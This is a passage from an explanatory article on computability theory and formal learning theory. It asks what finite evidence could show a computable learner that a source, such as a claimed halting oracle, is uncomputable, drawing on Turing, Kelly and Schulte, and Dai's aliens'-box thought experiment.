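# What Evidence Could Convince a Computable Learner That It Faces an Uncomputable Process

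## Uncomputable processes and the limits of finite data

A process is computable if some computer program, with unlimited time and memory, would produce the same behaviour, and uncomputable if no program would. Logicians have known since the 1930s that specific uncomputable sequences and functions exist in mathematics, but it is an open question in physics whether anything in nature behaves like one. Whether an observer could ever find out is a question for the philosophy of science and for learning theory, the mathematical study of what a method can infer from data.

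A computable learner is a program that reads observations and outputs predictions or judgments about hypotheses. Its data stream is the infinite sequence of observations the source would produce, but at any time the learner has seen only a finite part of it. Every finite sequence can be produced by some program, so the observations can never prove that the source is uncomputable. Most work on the subject concerns what weaker kinds of evidence can show.

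### Turing machines and computable sequences

The standard definition of a program goes back to Alan Turing's 1936 paper. A Turing machine has a finite number of internal states and a tape of squares, each of which is blank or holds one symbol. The machine scans one square at a time. Its current state and the symbol in that square determine which symbol it prints, which direction it moves and which state it enters next. The list of these rules is the machine's program, which can be very short. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* gives a two-rule program that prints 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on forever.

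The definition sets no limit on the length of the tape or the number of steps in a computation. Some computable functions would therefore need more memory than all the atoms in the universe could supply. Calling a process uncomputable is a strong claim, because even a larger or faster computer would not help.

A sequence of digits is computable if some Turing machine can write it out one digit after another, as with the digits of π. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* gives a counting argument that some sequences are not computable. A program is a finite text, so all programs fit in a single numbered list. Georg Cantor proved in 1874 that no such list can hold all the real numbers, so there are more endless sequences of digits than programs to print them.

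Turing also described a universal machine, which reads the rules of any other machine from its tape and carries them out. One program can therefore examine or run another, and a learner can search through programs for one that fits its data. Any program that would have produced the observations so far is a computable rival to the hypothesis that the source is uncomputable.

The Church–Turing thesis holds that a Turing machine can do whatever a person could do by following exact rules with pencil and paper, so it does not settle whether nature contains uncomputable processes. The physical Church–Turing thesis is a separate and bolder claim that no physical process can compute more than a Turing machine can. Anyone who claims to have an uncomputable device is denying the physical thesis.

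### The halting problem and oracles

The halting problem is to decide, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. A program that looks for the first prime number above one million soon stops. A program that looks for positive whole numbers a, b and c with a³ + b³ = c³ never stops. Mathematicians know this from a proof, since running the program could never have shown it.

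No program can do this. The usual argument supposes that one can and derives a contradiction:

1. Let H be a program that receives the text of any program P together with an input, always finishes, and correctly answers whether P halts on that input.
2. Use H to write a second program, D. Given the text of P, D calls H to find out whether P halts when its input is its own text. If the answer is yes, D enters an endless loop. If the answer is no, D stops.
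3. Run D on its own text. If D stops, H must have answered that D does not stop. If D loops, H must have answered that it stops. Either way H was wrong, which contradicts the first step.

Logicians call this a diagonal argument. In a table with a row for every program and a column for every program's text, D behaves differently from each program in the column for that program's own text, so D cannot have a row.

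If a program halts, running it will eventually confirm this, but there is no general way to compute how long to wait before concluding that it never will. Toby Ord, in *Hypercomputation* (2002), describes the shift function, which gives the largest number of steps that a Turing machine with n states can take before halting. A computable upper bound on this function would solve the halting problem, because one could run each machine for that many steps and conclude that any machine still running will never halt. Since the halting problem is uncomputable, no computable function bounds the shift function from above.

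The halting problem also yields a specific uncomputable sequence, called the halting bits. Given a numbered list of all programs, the nth bit is 1 if the nth program halts and 0 if it does not.

In 1939 Turing described machines with access to an oracle, which gives correct answers to a fixed class of questions in a single step. A halting oracle determines whether any given ordinary program ever stops. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recursive Functions* shows that the diagonal argument still applies to machines with oracles. A machine with a halting oracle can solve the halting problem for ordinary programs, but it can't determine in general which machines with a halting oracle halt. A stronger oracle could solve that problem, but machines using it would have their own unsolvable halting problem, so there are degrees of uncomputability with no highest degree.

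### "There is" and "for all"

Logicians also grade statements by how often "there is" and "for all" alternate in them. A statement's grade determines what evidence a finite run of a program can give about it.

| Statement | Form | What a finite run can show |
|---|---|---|
| This program halts | There is a step at which it has stopped | Can confirm, cannot refute |
| This program never halts | For all steps, it is still running | Can refute, cannot confirm |
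| This program halts on every input | For all inputs, there is a step at which it has stopped | Neither |
| This program halts on only finitely many inputs | There is a size such that, for all larger inputs and all steps, it is still running | Neither |

These forms are called, in order, Σ1, Π1, Π2 and Σ2. The letter shows which phrase comes first (Σ for "there is", Π for "for all"), and the number shows how many blocks of such phrases there are.

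No finite set of runs can confirm or refute the claim that a program halts on every input. A program that has halted on the first thousand inputs may still fail to halt on the next, and if it has run for a year on input 1,001, it may still stop tomorrow. A halting oracle would settle the first two statements in the table, but it would not settle the last two for every program. Stephen Kleene proved in 1943 that every level of this grading contains properties that cannot be defined at any lower level.

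### Four meanings of "uncomputable process"

Writers use "uncomputable" for at least four kinds of source, and evidence for one may not be evidence for another.

A source may produce a fixed uncomputable sequence, as a machine that printed the halting bits in order would. Its output would involve no randomness, so two such machines would print the same sequence.

A fair coin, by contrast, has computable probabilities, since a very short program can state that each side has probability one half on every toss. Yet an endless run of tosses produces an uncomputable sequence with probability one. Each particular endless sequence has probability zero, and there are only countably many computable sequences because each needs a program to generate it, so together they also have probability zero. A learner that knows the coin is fair knows all that can be known about future tosses before they happen.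 Quantum physics may well supply sources of this sort, but their outcomes, like coin tosses, would not reveal which programs halt. *Is Feasibility in Physics Limited by Fantasy Alone?* (2009) treats physical randomness as a resource for tasks such as testing whether a number is prime, and deals separately with the prospect of a physical mechanism that computes the halting function.

The probabilities might also be uncomputable. For example, a coin's chance of landing heads could be a number between 0 and 1 whose binary digits are the halting bits. Each toss would look ordinary, but the long-run frequency of heads would reveal those bits. *An experimental uncertainty implied by failure of the physical Church-Turing thesis* (2006) similarly argues that if a constant of nature is uncomputable, repeated measurements with independent noise would reveal more and more of its digits. The error in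 an estimated frequency shrinks as the inverse square root of the number of tosses, so each further binary digit requires about four times as many tosses. Ten digits take roughly a million tosses and twenty take roughly a trillion. At every stage, a coin with a computable bias very close to the true one would fit the record about as well.

Finally, the source may be a device that answers questions of a type that no program can answer correctly in every case. A halting oracle is the standard example. The learner can ask the device the question whose answer it would find most informative, a choice it doesn't have with a sequence that arrives in a fixed order.

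### The aliens' box

An often-cited story about such a device comes from *is induction unformalizable?*, a mailing list post by Wei Dai (2005). An advanced alien civilisation contacts Earth and reports that some fundamental laws of physics are not computable. The aliens say they can make black boxes that work as halting oracles, at one query per hour. They hand over one free sample and offer more at a reasonable price, on condition that nobody opens a box to see how it works.

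In Dai's thought experiment, aliens offer to sell humanity a box that they say is a halting oracle. Scientists test a sample in every way they can think of and find no evidence against the claim. Many people are ready to buy, but the artificial intelligence that protects Earth from interstellar fraud forbids the sale. It uses a universal prior that gives weight only to computable hypotheses, so it assigns halting oracles a probability of zero and attributes the sample's record to luck. Dai took this to show that the formal rule misses something in the ordinary human idea of learning from experience, since enough evidence could convince people that the box was an oracle.

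The idea of an unexplained oracle goes back at least to 1958, when the logician Martin Davis asked in a textbook how anyone could rule out someday being presented with a device that computes an uncomputable function. In *Physics and metaphysics looks at computation*, also from 2005, Karl Svozil took up Davis's question and supposed, as Dai did, that the device comes from extraterrestrial visitors. Svozil put it in a black box with a keyboard and a display, reasoning that only the relation between inputs and outputs matters for verification.

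A later variant on the forum LessWrong, in a discussion headed *polarized gamma rays and manifest infinity*, replaces the box with a sheet of paper bearing a thousand binary digits. The aliens describe these as the start of Chaitin's omega, the probability that a randomly constructed program halts. Although omega is uncomputable, the thousand digits on the sheet are computable, because a program can contain them and print them. A buyer can doubt that the digits are correct, but the sheet is a finite text, whereas the box is supposed to go on answering.

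### Why no finite record proves the claim

Davis illustrated the basic difficulty in *Why there is no such discipline as hypercomputation* (2006) by imagining the unveiling of the first working hypercomputer, a physical device that computes something no Turing machine can. Its engineers guarantee that the numbers it prints form an uncomputable sequence. But the audience can only ever see finitely many of them, and any finite sequence begins infinitely many computable sequences and infinitely many uncomputable ones.

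Any record of n bits can be continued into either a computable or an uncomputable sequence. If it is followed by zeros forever, the sequence is computable, because a program can store the n bits, print them, and then print zeros. If it is followed by the halting bits, the sequence is uncomputable, because a program for the whole sequence could be turned into a program for the halting bits by skipping the first n places. Other computable or uncomputable endings would work equally well.

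For a device, the rival computable explanation is a stored table. Suppose the scientists have asked the aliens' box several thousand questions. A program that stores those questions with the box's answers, and replies "never stops" to everything else, agrees with the box on every test so far. The next query may well refute this program, but a table with one more row would then fit. No finite amount of testing can therefore refute the claim that some program matches the record. The table would also be small. At one query an hour, a century of testing yields about 877,000 yes-or-no answers, which fit into roughly 110 kilobytes, plus space for the questions.

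The table is a poor explanation of the box's success, because nobody could have filled it in beforehand without knowing what the scientists would ask. The logical point still holds, since it requires only that the program exist. A more believable explanation is an ordinary computer that is much better than anything on Earth. Finney (2005), replying to Dai two days later, supposed that the aliens had found a fast method for solving every problem whose solutions are easy to check. A box using that method would pass any test whose answers the scientists could readily verify, and it would still be a computer.

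Careful measurement does not solve the problem either. *An experimental uncertainty implied by failure of the physical Church-Turing thesis* reports the physicist David Deutsch's observation that a finite experiment produces a finite list of readings of finite precision, and every such list is computable.

In *reply to Toby Ord re hypercomputation*, sent to another mailing list, Davis (2004) accepted that some unknown physical process might compute the uncomputable. He concluded only that, because observation is finite, assuring oneself of this would be "fraught with difficulty". Ord had remarked that an inability to recognise such machines would not count against their existence. Davis agreed, and added that it would count against their usefulness.

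### The same argument against ordinary computers

Finite data cannot prove that a source is uncomputable, nor can they prove that it is computable. Any finite record can be continued with zeros, which makes the whole sequence computable, or with bits that encode which programs halt, which makes it uncomputable. Even if a light has blinked once a second for ten years, it is logically possible that its future blinks will encode which programs halt.

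Chow (2004), in *The Myth of Hypercomputation*, argued against an earlier article by Davis that a finite set of measurements can no more establish that a box solves the halting problem than that a pocket calculator multiplies. The calculator has been used on only finitely many pairs of numbers, and its outputs fit multiplication no better than they fit a strange function that differs from it only on untried pairs. One could even describe the calculator as a truncated hypercomputer. Chow asked whether anyone could state exactly which extrapolations physics permits, so that belief in ordinary computers is justified but belief in a hypercomputer is not. Chow also thought that the literature had focused too much on whether such a machine could exist and too little on whether people could "*come to believe*" that they had one.

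Every universal law goes beyond the evidence for it. This is the problem of induction, which philosophers usually trace to David Hume. Physicists have tested the conservation of energy in a finite number of cases and apply it to all, yet nobody concludes that the law is unworthy of belief. Finite testing is therefore not a sufficient reason for refusing to believe that the box is a halting oracle. The same objection applies equally to calculators, so it gives no special reason to doubt halting oracles.

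The box's answers can still be harder to check than the calculator's. Anyone can check a product by working it out again, but when the box answers "never stops", no run of the program, however long, can confirm it. As *How to acknowledge hypercomputation?* (2007) points out, only a proof can verify that a program never halts. An ordinary law is hard to confirm because we have to generalize from observed cases, whereas observation may be unable to confirm even a single one of the box's answers.

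Kevin Kelly, a philosopher who works on learning theory, has argued that the problem of induction and the problem of uncomputability are the same. A program that has run for an hour may still halt in the next second, so someone watching it is in much the same position as someone wondering whether the sun will rise tomorrow. Yet epistemologists excuse people for not knowing whether the sun will rise and blame them for not knowing whether the program will halt.

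### Standards weaker than proof

In *Uncomputability* (2004), Kelly proposes judging work on uncomputable problems as we would judge an empirical inquiry that approaches the truth without ever establishing that it has reached it. The halting problem shows how much this relaxes the usual standard. Suppose one program monitors another and guesses "never halts" until the other stops, then changes its guess to "halts". This procedure is computable, and for every monitored program its guess is eventually right and stays right, after at most one change. But if the monitored program runs forever, the monitoring program can never report that its guess is final.

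Learning theorists distinguish several such standards. A hypothesis is refutable with certainty if some method rejects it after finitely many observations exactly when it is false. "Every bit in this stream is 0" meets that standard, since a single 1 refutes it. A hypothesis is verifiable in the limit if some method settles on "true" for good exactly when the hypothesis is true, without ever signaling that it has settled. "Only finitely many bits are 1" meets this standard, because a method that answers "true" after each 0 and "false" after each 1 settles on "true" exactly when the 1s run out. A hypothesis is refutable in the limit if some method settles on "false" for good exactly when the hypothesis is false. Swapping the two answers in the previous method shows that "infinitely many bits are 1" meets this standard. The claim that a stream is computable has a more complicated form than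 any of these: there is a program such that, for every position, there is a step at which it prints the right bit.

An observer may also settle for degrees of confidence, either by assigning probabilities to the rival hypotheses and revising them as answers come in, or by running a statistical test. *An experimental uncertainty implied by failure of the physical Church-Turing thesis* uses a statistical test. The null hypothesis is that a supposed oracle is genuine, and the experimenter tries to refute it. The paper compares this procedure to how physicists validate a theory.

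Ord argues in *Hypercomputation* that the only real ground for trusting a physical source of uncomputable bits is that the best available physical theory predicts it will produce them. He argues that this is no worse than checking the bits by machine, because confidence in a checking process cannot exceed confidence in the physics it depends on. The aliens' terms of sale prevent the scientists from examining the mechanism inside the box, but not from using their own instruments to test the aliens' other claim, that some of the fundamental laws of physics are not computable.

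## What a learner can settle by watching a stream of data without end

A learner that can only watch a stream receives observations one at a time, in an order it cannot influence. After each observation, it either outputs a verdict on some hypothesis about the whole stream or withholds one. A method meets a standard of success only if its verdicts satisfy that standard on every logically possible stream. Success on a single stream would be trivial, because a program could always print the right verdict for that stream without reading any data.

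### Standards of success and their logical form

Two other standards supplement refutation with certainty, verification in the limit and refutation in the limit. A hypothesis is verifiable with certainty if some method outputs "true" after finitely many observations when the hypothesis is true, and never does when it is false. It is decidable in the limit if some method eventually reaches the correct verdict and never changes it, whether the hypothesis is true or false.

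| Standard | Logical form | Example for a stream of bits |
|---|---|---|
| Verifiable with certainty | Σ1 | Some bit is 1 |
| Refutable with certainty | Π1 | Every bit is 0 |
| Decidable in the limit | Both Σ2 and Π2 | Exactly one bit is 1 |
| Verifiable in the limit | Σ2 | Only finitely many bits are 1 |
| Refutable in the limit | Π2 | Infinitely many bits are 1 |

By a 1965 theorem connecting the first two columns, a computable learner can meet a standard exactly when the hypothesis has the form beside it. Kelly and Schulte (1995) credit the theorem to E. M. Gold and Hilary Putnam in *The Computable Testability of Theories Making Uncomputable Predictions*.

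The Σ2 row shows why. Such a hypothesis states that some number n passes every one of an endless series of checks on the data. The learner starts with n = 0 and answers "true" while the checks succeed. When one fails, it answers "false" once and moves on to the next n. If the hypothesis is true, the learner eventually reaches an n that passes every check, and it answers "true" from then on. If the hypothesis is false, every n eventually fails a check, so the learner answers "false" infinitely often. Conversely, if some method verifies a hypothesis in the limit, then the hypothesis is true exactly when there is a stage after which the method always answers "true", and that statement is itself Σ2.

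### Hume's bread and the halting problem

The same theorem holds for questions that involve no data, such as whether a given program ever halts. Carnegie Mellon University's *Computational Epistemology* pairs the hypothesis that a computation will never halt with David Hume's example, that bread will never cease to nourish, since both are refutable but not verifiable with certainty. Data about bread keep arriving forever, whereas the program is given in full at the start but may never finish running. On this view, philosophers should have drawn their main distinction between the grades of solvability in the table, rather than between what can be known by reason and what can be known only by experience.

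*Uncomputability* credits the basic idea to Putnam and Gold, and adds an argument that a preference for simple answers helps in both domains. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) explains the advantage by counting changes of mind. Someone who answers "all ravens are black" until another colour turns up changes the answer at most once. Someone who starts with "some raven is not black" must drop that answer after seeing enough black ravens, because otherwise they would never reach the truth if all ravens were black. A white raven may then force a second change. By the same count, it is better to answer "never halts" until a program halts.

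This kind of simplicity does not favour computable explanations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out a definition by Konstantin Genin and Kevin Kelly: one hypothesis is simpler than another if every record that fits the first also fits the second, but some record fits only the second. A record that includes a white raven fits only "some raven is not black", so "all ravens are black" is simpler. Every finite record fits both "this stream is computable" and "this stream is uncomputable", so neither is simpler than the other. A preference for short programs is a different principle that needs its own defence.

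A halting oracle would answer the question about the program but not the one about the bread. A computable learner trying to determine whether its stream is computable faces both difficulties, because it must wait for data and for programs that may never print their next bit.

### Three results on "this stream is computable"

An unlimited learner, which may consult any list or table, even one that no program could produce, can verify in the limit that a stream is computable. The computable sequences can be put in one numbered list, as programs can. After each bit, the learner finds the first sequence on the list that agrees with all the data so far. It answers "computable" if this is the same sequence it found one bit earlier, and "uncomputable" if the sequence has changed.

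Suppose the stream is the 5,000th sequence on the list of computable sequences. Each of the 4,999 sequences before it disagrees with the stream somewhere, so after finitely many bits the first sequence that matches the data stops changing, and the learner answers "computable" from then on. If the stream is uncomputable, every sequence on the list eventually disagrees with it, so the first match changes infinitely often and the learner never settles on "computable".

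Belot, in *Mechanical Turkeys*, calls this strategy learning by enumeration and shows why no program can produce the list it needs. If a program could list all the computable sequences, another program could print the opposite of the first bit of the first sequence, the opposite of the second bit of the second sequence, and so on. The result would be a computable sequence missing from the list. A learner with a halting oracle could avoid this problem by going through all programs and striking out any that prints a wrong bit or never prints a bit it should have printed.

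The second result is that no learner, however powerful, can refute "this stream is computable" in the limit. Such a learner would have to settle on "uncomputable" for every uncomputable stream and for no computable one. To see why this is impossible, imagine two players who write a stream together, each adding a finite block of bits in turn:

- In round k, Player 1 adds one bit, chosen to differ from the bit in that position of the kth computable sequence. Whatever Player 2 does, the finished stream differs from every computable sequence.
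- Player 2 adds zeros. If the zeros went on forever the stream would be computable, so at some point along them the learner must give an answer other than "uncomputable". Player 2 stops there.

The finished stream is uncomputable, but the learner departs from the verdict "uncomputable" in every round, so it never settles on it. This is a Baire category argument. Mathematicians call a set of streams meagre if a player in a game of this kind can always steer the result out of it, as Player 1 does here. The computable streams form a meagre set, but every finite record can be extended to a computable stream, so Player 2 can always use such an extension.

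The third result is that a computable learner cannot even verify in the limit that a stream is computable. Suppose one could. It would be a program that always produces its verdict in finite time and settles on "computable" exactly when the stream is computable.

1. Take any finite record. Continuing it with the halting bits would make the stream uncomputable, and on that stream the learner must not settle on "computable". Every record therefore has a longer extension on which the learner does not answer "computable".
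2. A program can find such an extension. It goes through the longer records in order of length, runs the learner on each one, and stops at the first on which the learner does not answer "computable". Step 1 guarantees that the search ends.
3. Let the program start with the empty record and repeat the search from each extension it finds. The records grow into one endless stream, which is computable because a program writes it.
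4. Along this computable stream the learner fails to answer "computable" infinitely often, so it never settles on the right verdict. This contradicts the assumption.

The argument does not apply to the unlimited learner, because step 2 runs the learner as part of a program. If the learner were unlimited, the resulting stream might not be computable.

The results fit the logical form of "this stream is computable", which means that there is a program such that, for every position in the stream, there is a step at which the program prints the right bit. This statement has three alternating quantifiers ("there is", "for every", "there is"), and verification in the limit allows only two. A halting oracle removes the last one because it can determine at once whether a program ever prints the right bit.

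### What a narrower question allows

The results assume that any logically possible stream could occur, and background knowledge can change them. Learning by enumeration works for any countable set of candidates, as Belot notes, and the candidates need not be computable. The sequences that people could define in a given language form a countable set, because each definition is a finite text. If an unlimited learner could assume that its stream was in this set, it would identify the sequence and so settle on the right verdict about its computability. The second result therefore depends on the uncountably many uncomputable streams that nobody can define.

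A time limit helps a computable learner in a different way. When testing the hypothesis that some program prints each bit n of the stream within 2ⁿ steps, the learner can rule out a program as soon as it misses a deadline, so it never has to wait indefinitely. The hypothesis is therefore Σ2, and a computable learner can verify it in the limit. But if the hypothesis is false, the learner cannot tell whether the source is uncomputable or a program that needs more time.

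Learning theorists have mostly studied the case where the source is known to be computable and the learner has to find its program. *Learning Algorithms in the Limit* (2025) restates Gold's 1967 definition, under which a method learns a class of functions in the limit if, for every function in the class and every order of observations, it settles on the correct function after finitely many mistakes. *Algorithmic identification of probabilities is hard* (2014) defines a weaker kind of success, in which the learner may keep switching between programs as long as all its guesses from some point on produce the right sequence. No computable learner achieves even this on every computable sequence.

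No program can learn to predict the next bit of every computable stream, either. Given any program that predicts the next bit from the bits so far, a second program can run it and print the opposite of each prediction. The resulting stream is computable, yet the predictor is wrong about every bit. So even an endless run of failed predictions does not prove that the source is uncomputable.

### Hypotheses that fix every observation

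The claim that a stream consists of the halting bits looks easier to test than the claim that the stream is merely uncomputable. It is a complete hypothesis, meaning it fixes every future observation, so one wrong bit would make it false. The natural test is to derive its next prediction, compare it with the data and reject the hypothesis on a mismatch. Kelly and Schulte asked whether a computer that cannot derive the predictions could still test the hypothesis reliably. The answer depends on how many different observations are possible at each step.

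No learner can verify a complete hypothesis with certainty if at least two observations are possible at every step. Even if the data match the hypothesis until the learner announces "true", the next observation can contradict it. Kelly and Schulte trace this argument to the ancient sceptic Sextus Empiricus.

Verification in the limit is a more promising aim. For streams of bits, however, and for any stream with finitely many possible observations at each step, Kelly and Schulte proved that a computable learner can verify a complete hypothesis in the limit only if its predictions are computable. The proof turns the learner into a program that computes them:

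1. Let s be the one stream on which the hypothesis is true. From some stage N onward, the learner answers "true" on s every time.
2. Arrange all finite records in a tree, in which each record branches into two longer ones, ending in 0 and in 1. Call a record alive if the learner has answered "true" at every stage from N up to the end of that record. The records that belong to s always stay alive.
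3. Consider a record at least N bits long that already differs from s. Its living extensions must run out at some length. If they did not, they would form an infinite tree with at most two branches at each point, and by a theorem called König's lemma such a tree contains an endless path. The learner would settle on "true" along that path, although the hypothesis is false there.
4. To find the first k bits of s, for any k of at least N, a program builds the tree level by level until all the living records begin with the same k bits. Step 3 guarantees that this happens, and the shared bits must belong to s because its records never die.

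The proof works even if nobody knows the value of N, because a program containing N exists as long as N is a whole number.

It follows that no computable learner can verify in the limit that a stream consists of the halting bits, the digits of Chaitin's omega, or any other particular uncomputable sequence of bits.

A computable learner can, however, refute the halting-bits hypothesis in the limit. It runs all programs side by side as the bits arrive. If a program with bit 0 halts, the learner answers "false" forever. It can't catch a wrong 1 this way, because a program that never halts looks the same as one that has yet to halt. So it waits on the first 1 whose program is still running and answers "false" until that program halts. Then it answers "true" once and moves on to the next unconfirmed 1. If some 1 is wrong, the learner eventually waits on it forever and settles on "false". If every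 bit is right, each wait ends, so it answers "true" infinitely often.

On a genuine stream of halting bits, this learner never settles on "false" or "true". By the tree argument, any program that does settle on "true" for such a stream must fail on some other stream.

Kelly and Schulte worked out the corresponding limits for every standard, including those for incomplete hypotheses, which don't predict every observation. The table gives the strongest general guarantee about how well a program can tell whether a hypothesis entails a given prediction. "None" means that the predictions can lie beyond every level of the arithmetical grading.

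| What a computable learner can do with the hypothesis | Complete, finitely many possible observations | Complete, infinitely many | Complete or incomplete, finitely many | Complete or incomplete, infinitely many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decide it with certainty | Cannot occur | Cannot occur | Decidable with certainty | Refutable with certainty |
| Verify it with certainty | Cannot occur | Cannot occur | Refutable with certainty | Refutable with certainty |
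| Refute it with certainty | Decidable with certainty | None | Verifiable with certainty | None |
| Decide it in the limit | Decidable with certainty | None | Refutable in the limit | None |
| Verify it in the limit | Decidable with certainty | None | Refutable in the limit | None |
| Refute it in the limit | None | None | None | None |

An incomplete hypothesis can make uncomputable predictions about bits and still be refutable with certainty. One of Kelly and Schulte's examples is the hypothesis that bit n is 0 whenever program n halts. Its predictions are uncomputable because no program can decide in general which programs halt. A learner can still run the programs and reject the hypothesis as soon as it finds an n for which program n halts and bit n is 1. But an all-zero stream is computable and also satisfies the hypothesis, so its truth would not show that the source was uncomputable.

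### When each observation can be any whole number

The tree argument fails if infinitely many observations are possible at each step, because a tree with infinitely many branches at a point can be infinite without containing an endless path. Suppose, for example, that the observations are whole numbers, and the hypothesis is that the nth number is the step at which program n halts, or 0 if it never halts. These predictions are uncomputable, since computing them would solve the halting problem.

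A computable learner can still refute this hypothesis with certainty. When the nth number is 700, it runs program n for 700 steps and rejects the hypothesis unless the program halts at exactly that step. When the number is 0, it keeps running the program as more data arrive and rejects the hypothesis if the program ever halts. The learner decides the hypothesis in the limit if it answers "true" until it finds an error and "false" from then on. If the stream does list the halting times, the learner is right from the start that it is watching a particular uncomputable stream, and it never changes its answer.

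Kelly and Schulte took this much further, using a classical result of David Hilbert and Paul Bernays. They described a stream of bits that encodes the truth or falsity of statements at every level of the arithmetical hierarchy. No single formula of arithmetic defines this stream, so predicting it takes far more than a halting oracle. A learner can still test the lowest-level bits by running programs. Each higher-level bit must agree with bits one level down, and only one stream meets all these conditions.

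The rules have the form "for all x there is a y", which a computable learner can refute only in the limit. Kelly and Schulte therefore paired each bit with a number giving the smallest y that works. The learner then no longer has to search for a y that may not exist. The resulting hypothesis is complete, and a computable learner can refute it with certainty, even though its predictions are not definable in arithmetic.

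The advantage depends on each number arriving whole. If halting times were sent bit by bit, with a marker after each number, a faulty source might send bits forever without reaching a marker, and the learner would never know that the number had no end. The tree argument would apply again, because each observation would be a single symbol from a finite set. It also applies to an instrument with a fixed number of possible readings.

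### Bayesian learners and success with probability one

A method that refutes the halting-times hypothesis cannot always reject it as soon as the data contradict it. Suppose the stream gives 0 for a program that halts at step one billion. This already contradicts the hypothesis, but the learner finds out only after running the program for a billion steps. No computable function of the data bounds the delay in every case.

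A Bayesian learner cannot delay in this way, because the rules of probability require it to give a hypothesis probability zero on any record that logically contradicts it. If the learner starts by giving a complete hypothesis positive probability, that probability stays above zero on exactly the records that agree with the hypothesis's predictions. Anyone who could compute the probabilities could therefore compute the predictions, by searching for a longer record on which the hypothesis still has positive probability.

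From this Kelly and Schulte derived a limit on Bayesian methods. For their complete hypothesis beyond arithmetic, no Bayesian whose probabilities are definable in arithmetic can assign a probability that approaches 1 on every stream where the hypothesis is true and 0 on every stream where it is false. This limit applies even to Bayesians far more powerful than any program, yet a computable learner that waits for more data succeeds on every stream. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that demanding immediate consistency ignores the value of a "wait and see more" strategy.

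In a footnote, Kelly and Schulte add the qualification that every Bayesian of this kind converges to the right verdict with probability one, as measured by its own prior probabilities. They leave readers to decide whether requiring success on every stream is too strict or requiring it only with probability one is too lenient. Suppes (1998), in *Review of Kevin Kelly, The Logic of Reliable Inquiry*, considered success with probability one good enough. He pointed out that most statisticians regard results that hold with probability one as about as close to certainty as the real world allows. He also objected that Kelly's book, which develops the same approach, contains no systematic examples from science that would justify a stricter standard.

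Success with probability one means very little here, though. A Bayesian whose probabilities are definable in arithmetic must give Kelly and Schulte's hypothesis probability zero from the start, since any positive value would make the hypothesis's predictions definable too. It can therefore never learn that the hypothesis is true, and it succeeds with probability one only because it gave probability zero to the one stream on which it fails. The artificial intelligence in Dai's story about the aliens' box was in the same position.

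The standard is even less useful for deciding whether a stream is computable. A Bayesian who treats every bit as a fair coin toss gives probability one to "uncomputable", while one who spreads all prior probability over computable sequences gives probability one to "computable". Neither ever changes its verdict, so they disagree on every stream, yet each is right with probability one under its own prior.

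### The idealisations behind the results

These theorems assume that the data contain no errors and that learners have unlimited memory and as much computing time as they need between observations. A learner may take any finite number of observations to settle, so a method that needed a trillion years would count as a success. A single misread number could lead a learner to permanently reject a true halting-times hypothesis, so real measurements would require a statistical version of the theory.

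Kelly and Schulte built their most extreme hypothesis for the proof. They asked whether any hypothesis of scientific interest has the same properties, and noted that work on computability in physics had not yet produced predictions as complex as those in many of their examples. Their negative results also concern the worst case. They show that no method succeeds on every stream, but a method might still succeed on the streams nature is likely to produce. The learner would need an independent reason to think its own stream was one of them.

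Kelly and Schulte also say that their theory leaves out experimentation, so their results do not cover a learner that can query a device such as the aliens' box.

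## Which claims of uncomputable power could be refuted if they were false

How much a learner gains by questioning the aliens' box, rather than only watching a stream, depends on what the seller has promised. In an online exchange, Jessica Taylor and Vanessa Kosoy, who research the mathematical theory of intelligent agents, discussed which promises a program could refute with certainty, if they were false, by questioning the box.

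### A box that answers only "halts" or "never halts"

Taylor started with the plain halting oracle. If the box wrongly answers "never halts", the buyer can run the program until it stops and show the seller the step at which it halted. If the box wrongly answers "halts", running the program never exposes the error, because the program runs forever.

A mathematical proof can expose some of these false "halts" answers. If the box answers "halts" for the program that looks for positive whole numbers with a³ + b³ = c³, the buyer can reply with the proof that there are none. But no method of proof covers every case. If a program could list correct proofs for all the programs that never halt, another program could solve the halting problem by running any given program while searching the list, since one or the other would eventually give the answer. The claim "This box is a halting oracle" is therefore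 not refutable with certainty.

### Making the box name a time

Taylor's first remedy was to require that whenever the box answers "halts", it also gives a number of steps within which the program halts. A halting oracle would take this form in constructive arithmetic, where a proof that something exists has to supply an example.

The buyer can now detect any wrong answer in finite time. If the box answers "5,000 steps", the buyer runs the program for that long, and the answer is wrong if the program is still running. If the box answers "never halts", the buyer keeps running the program, and the answer is wrong if it ever stops. One testing program can run all these checks in parallel, so it eventually rejects any false box and never rejects a true one. The box also still works as a plain halting oracle, because the buyer can ignore the numbers.

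The remedy also works for much stronger oracles, such as a box meant to decide whether a program halts on every input, which a halting oracle cannot do in general. If the box answers "no", it must name an input on which the program runs forever. If it answers "yes", then for any input the buyer chooses, it must return a number of steps within which the program halts on that input. Suppose the program runs forever on input 17 and the box answers "yes". The buyer will reach 17 by trying the inputs in order, and whatever number the box returns for it, the program will still be running after that many steps. If instead the program halts on every input and the box names 17 as an exception, the buyer can show that the box is wrong by running the program on 17 until it halts.

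A reader of Taylor's argument pointed out that for statements with more alternations of "there is" and "for all", the questioning becomes a game. The box chooses whether to defend or attack the statement, and the buyer takes the other side. The defender picks a number for each "there is", and the attacker picks one for each "for all". Once all the numbers are chosen, a program can calculate who won. The defender has a strategy that wins every game if the statement is true, and the attacker has one if it is false. A box that chooses the wrong side, or plays the right side badly, therefore loses to some sequence of moves, which the buyer can find by trying every sequence in turn.

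Taylor connected this to Karl Popper's view that a scientific hypothesis must be one that observations could refute. Taylor argued that anyone who accepts refutable hypotheses as meaningful has to accept that "this box is a hypercomputer" can be meaningful too, and should not dismiss it before looking at the evidence. Taylor did not argue that the hypothesis was likely to be true.

### Digits that never end

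Kosoy replied that no realistic observer receives an arbitrary whole number all at once, since people and machines take in a limited number of bits per second. The test then fails as it did for halting times sent bit by bit, because a faulty box could print digits forever without being caught.

Kosoy's example of such a box comes from logic. Peano arithmetic is a standard list of axioms for the whole numbers, and a model of it is any structure in which all the axioms hold. The ordinary whole numbers are one model. Nonstandard models also contain "numbers" larger than every ordinary one.

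A program that searches for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic, and stops if it finds one, shows how a box could follow such a model. If the axioms are consistent, the program never stops, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem they cannot prove that it never stops. They therefore have a model in which it does stop. Since the program does not stop at any ordinary step, the stopping step in that model must be one of the extra numbers.

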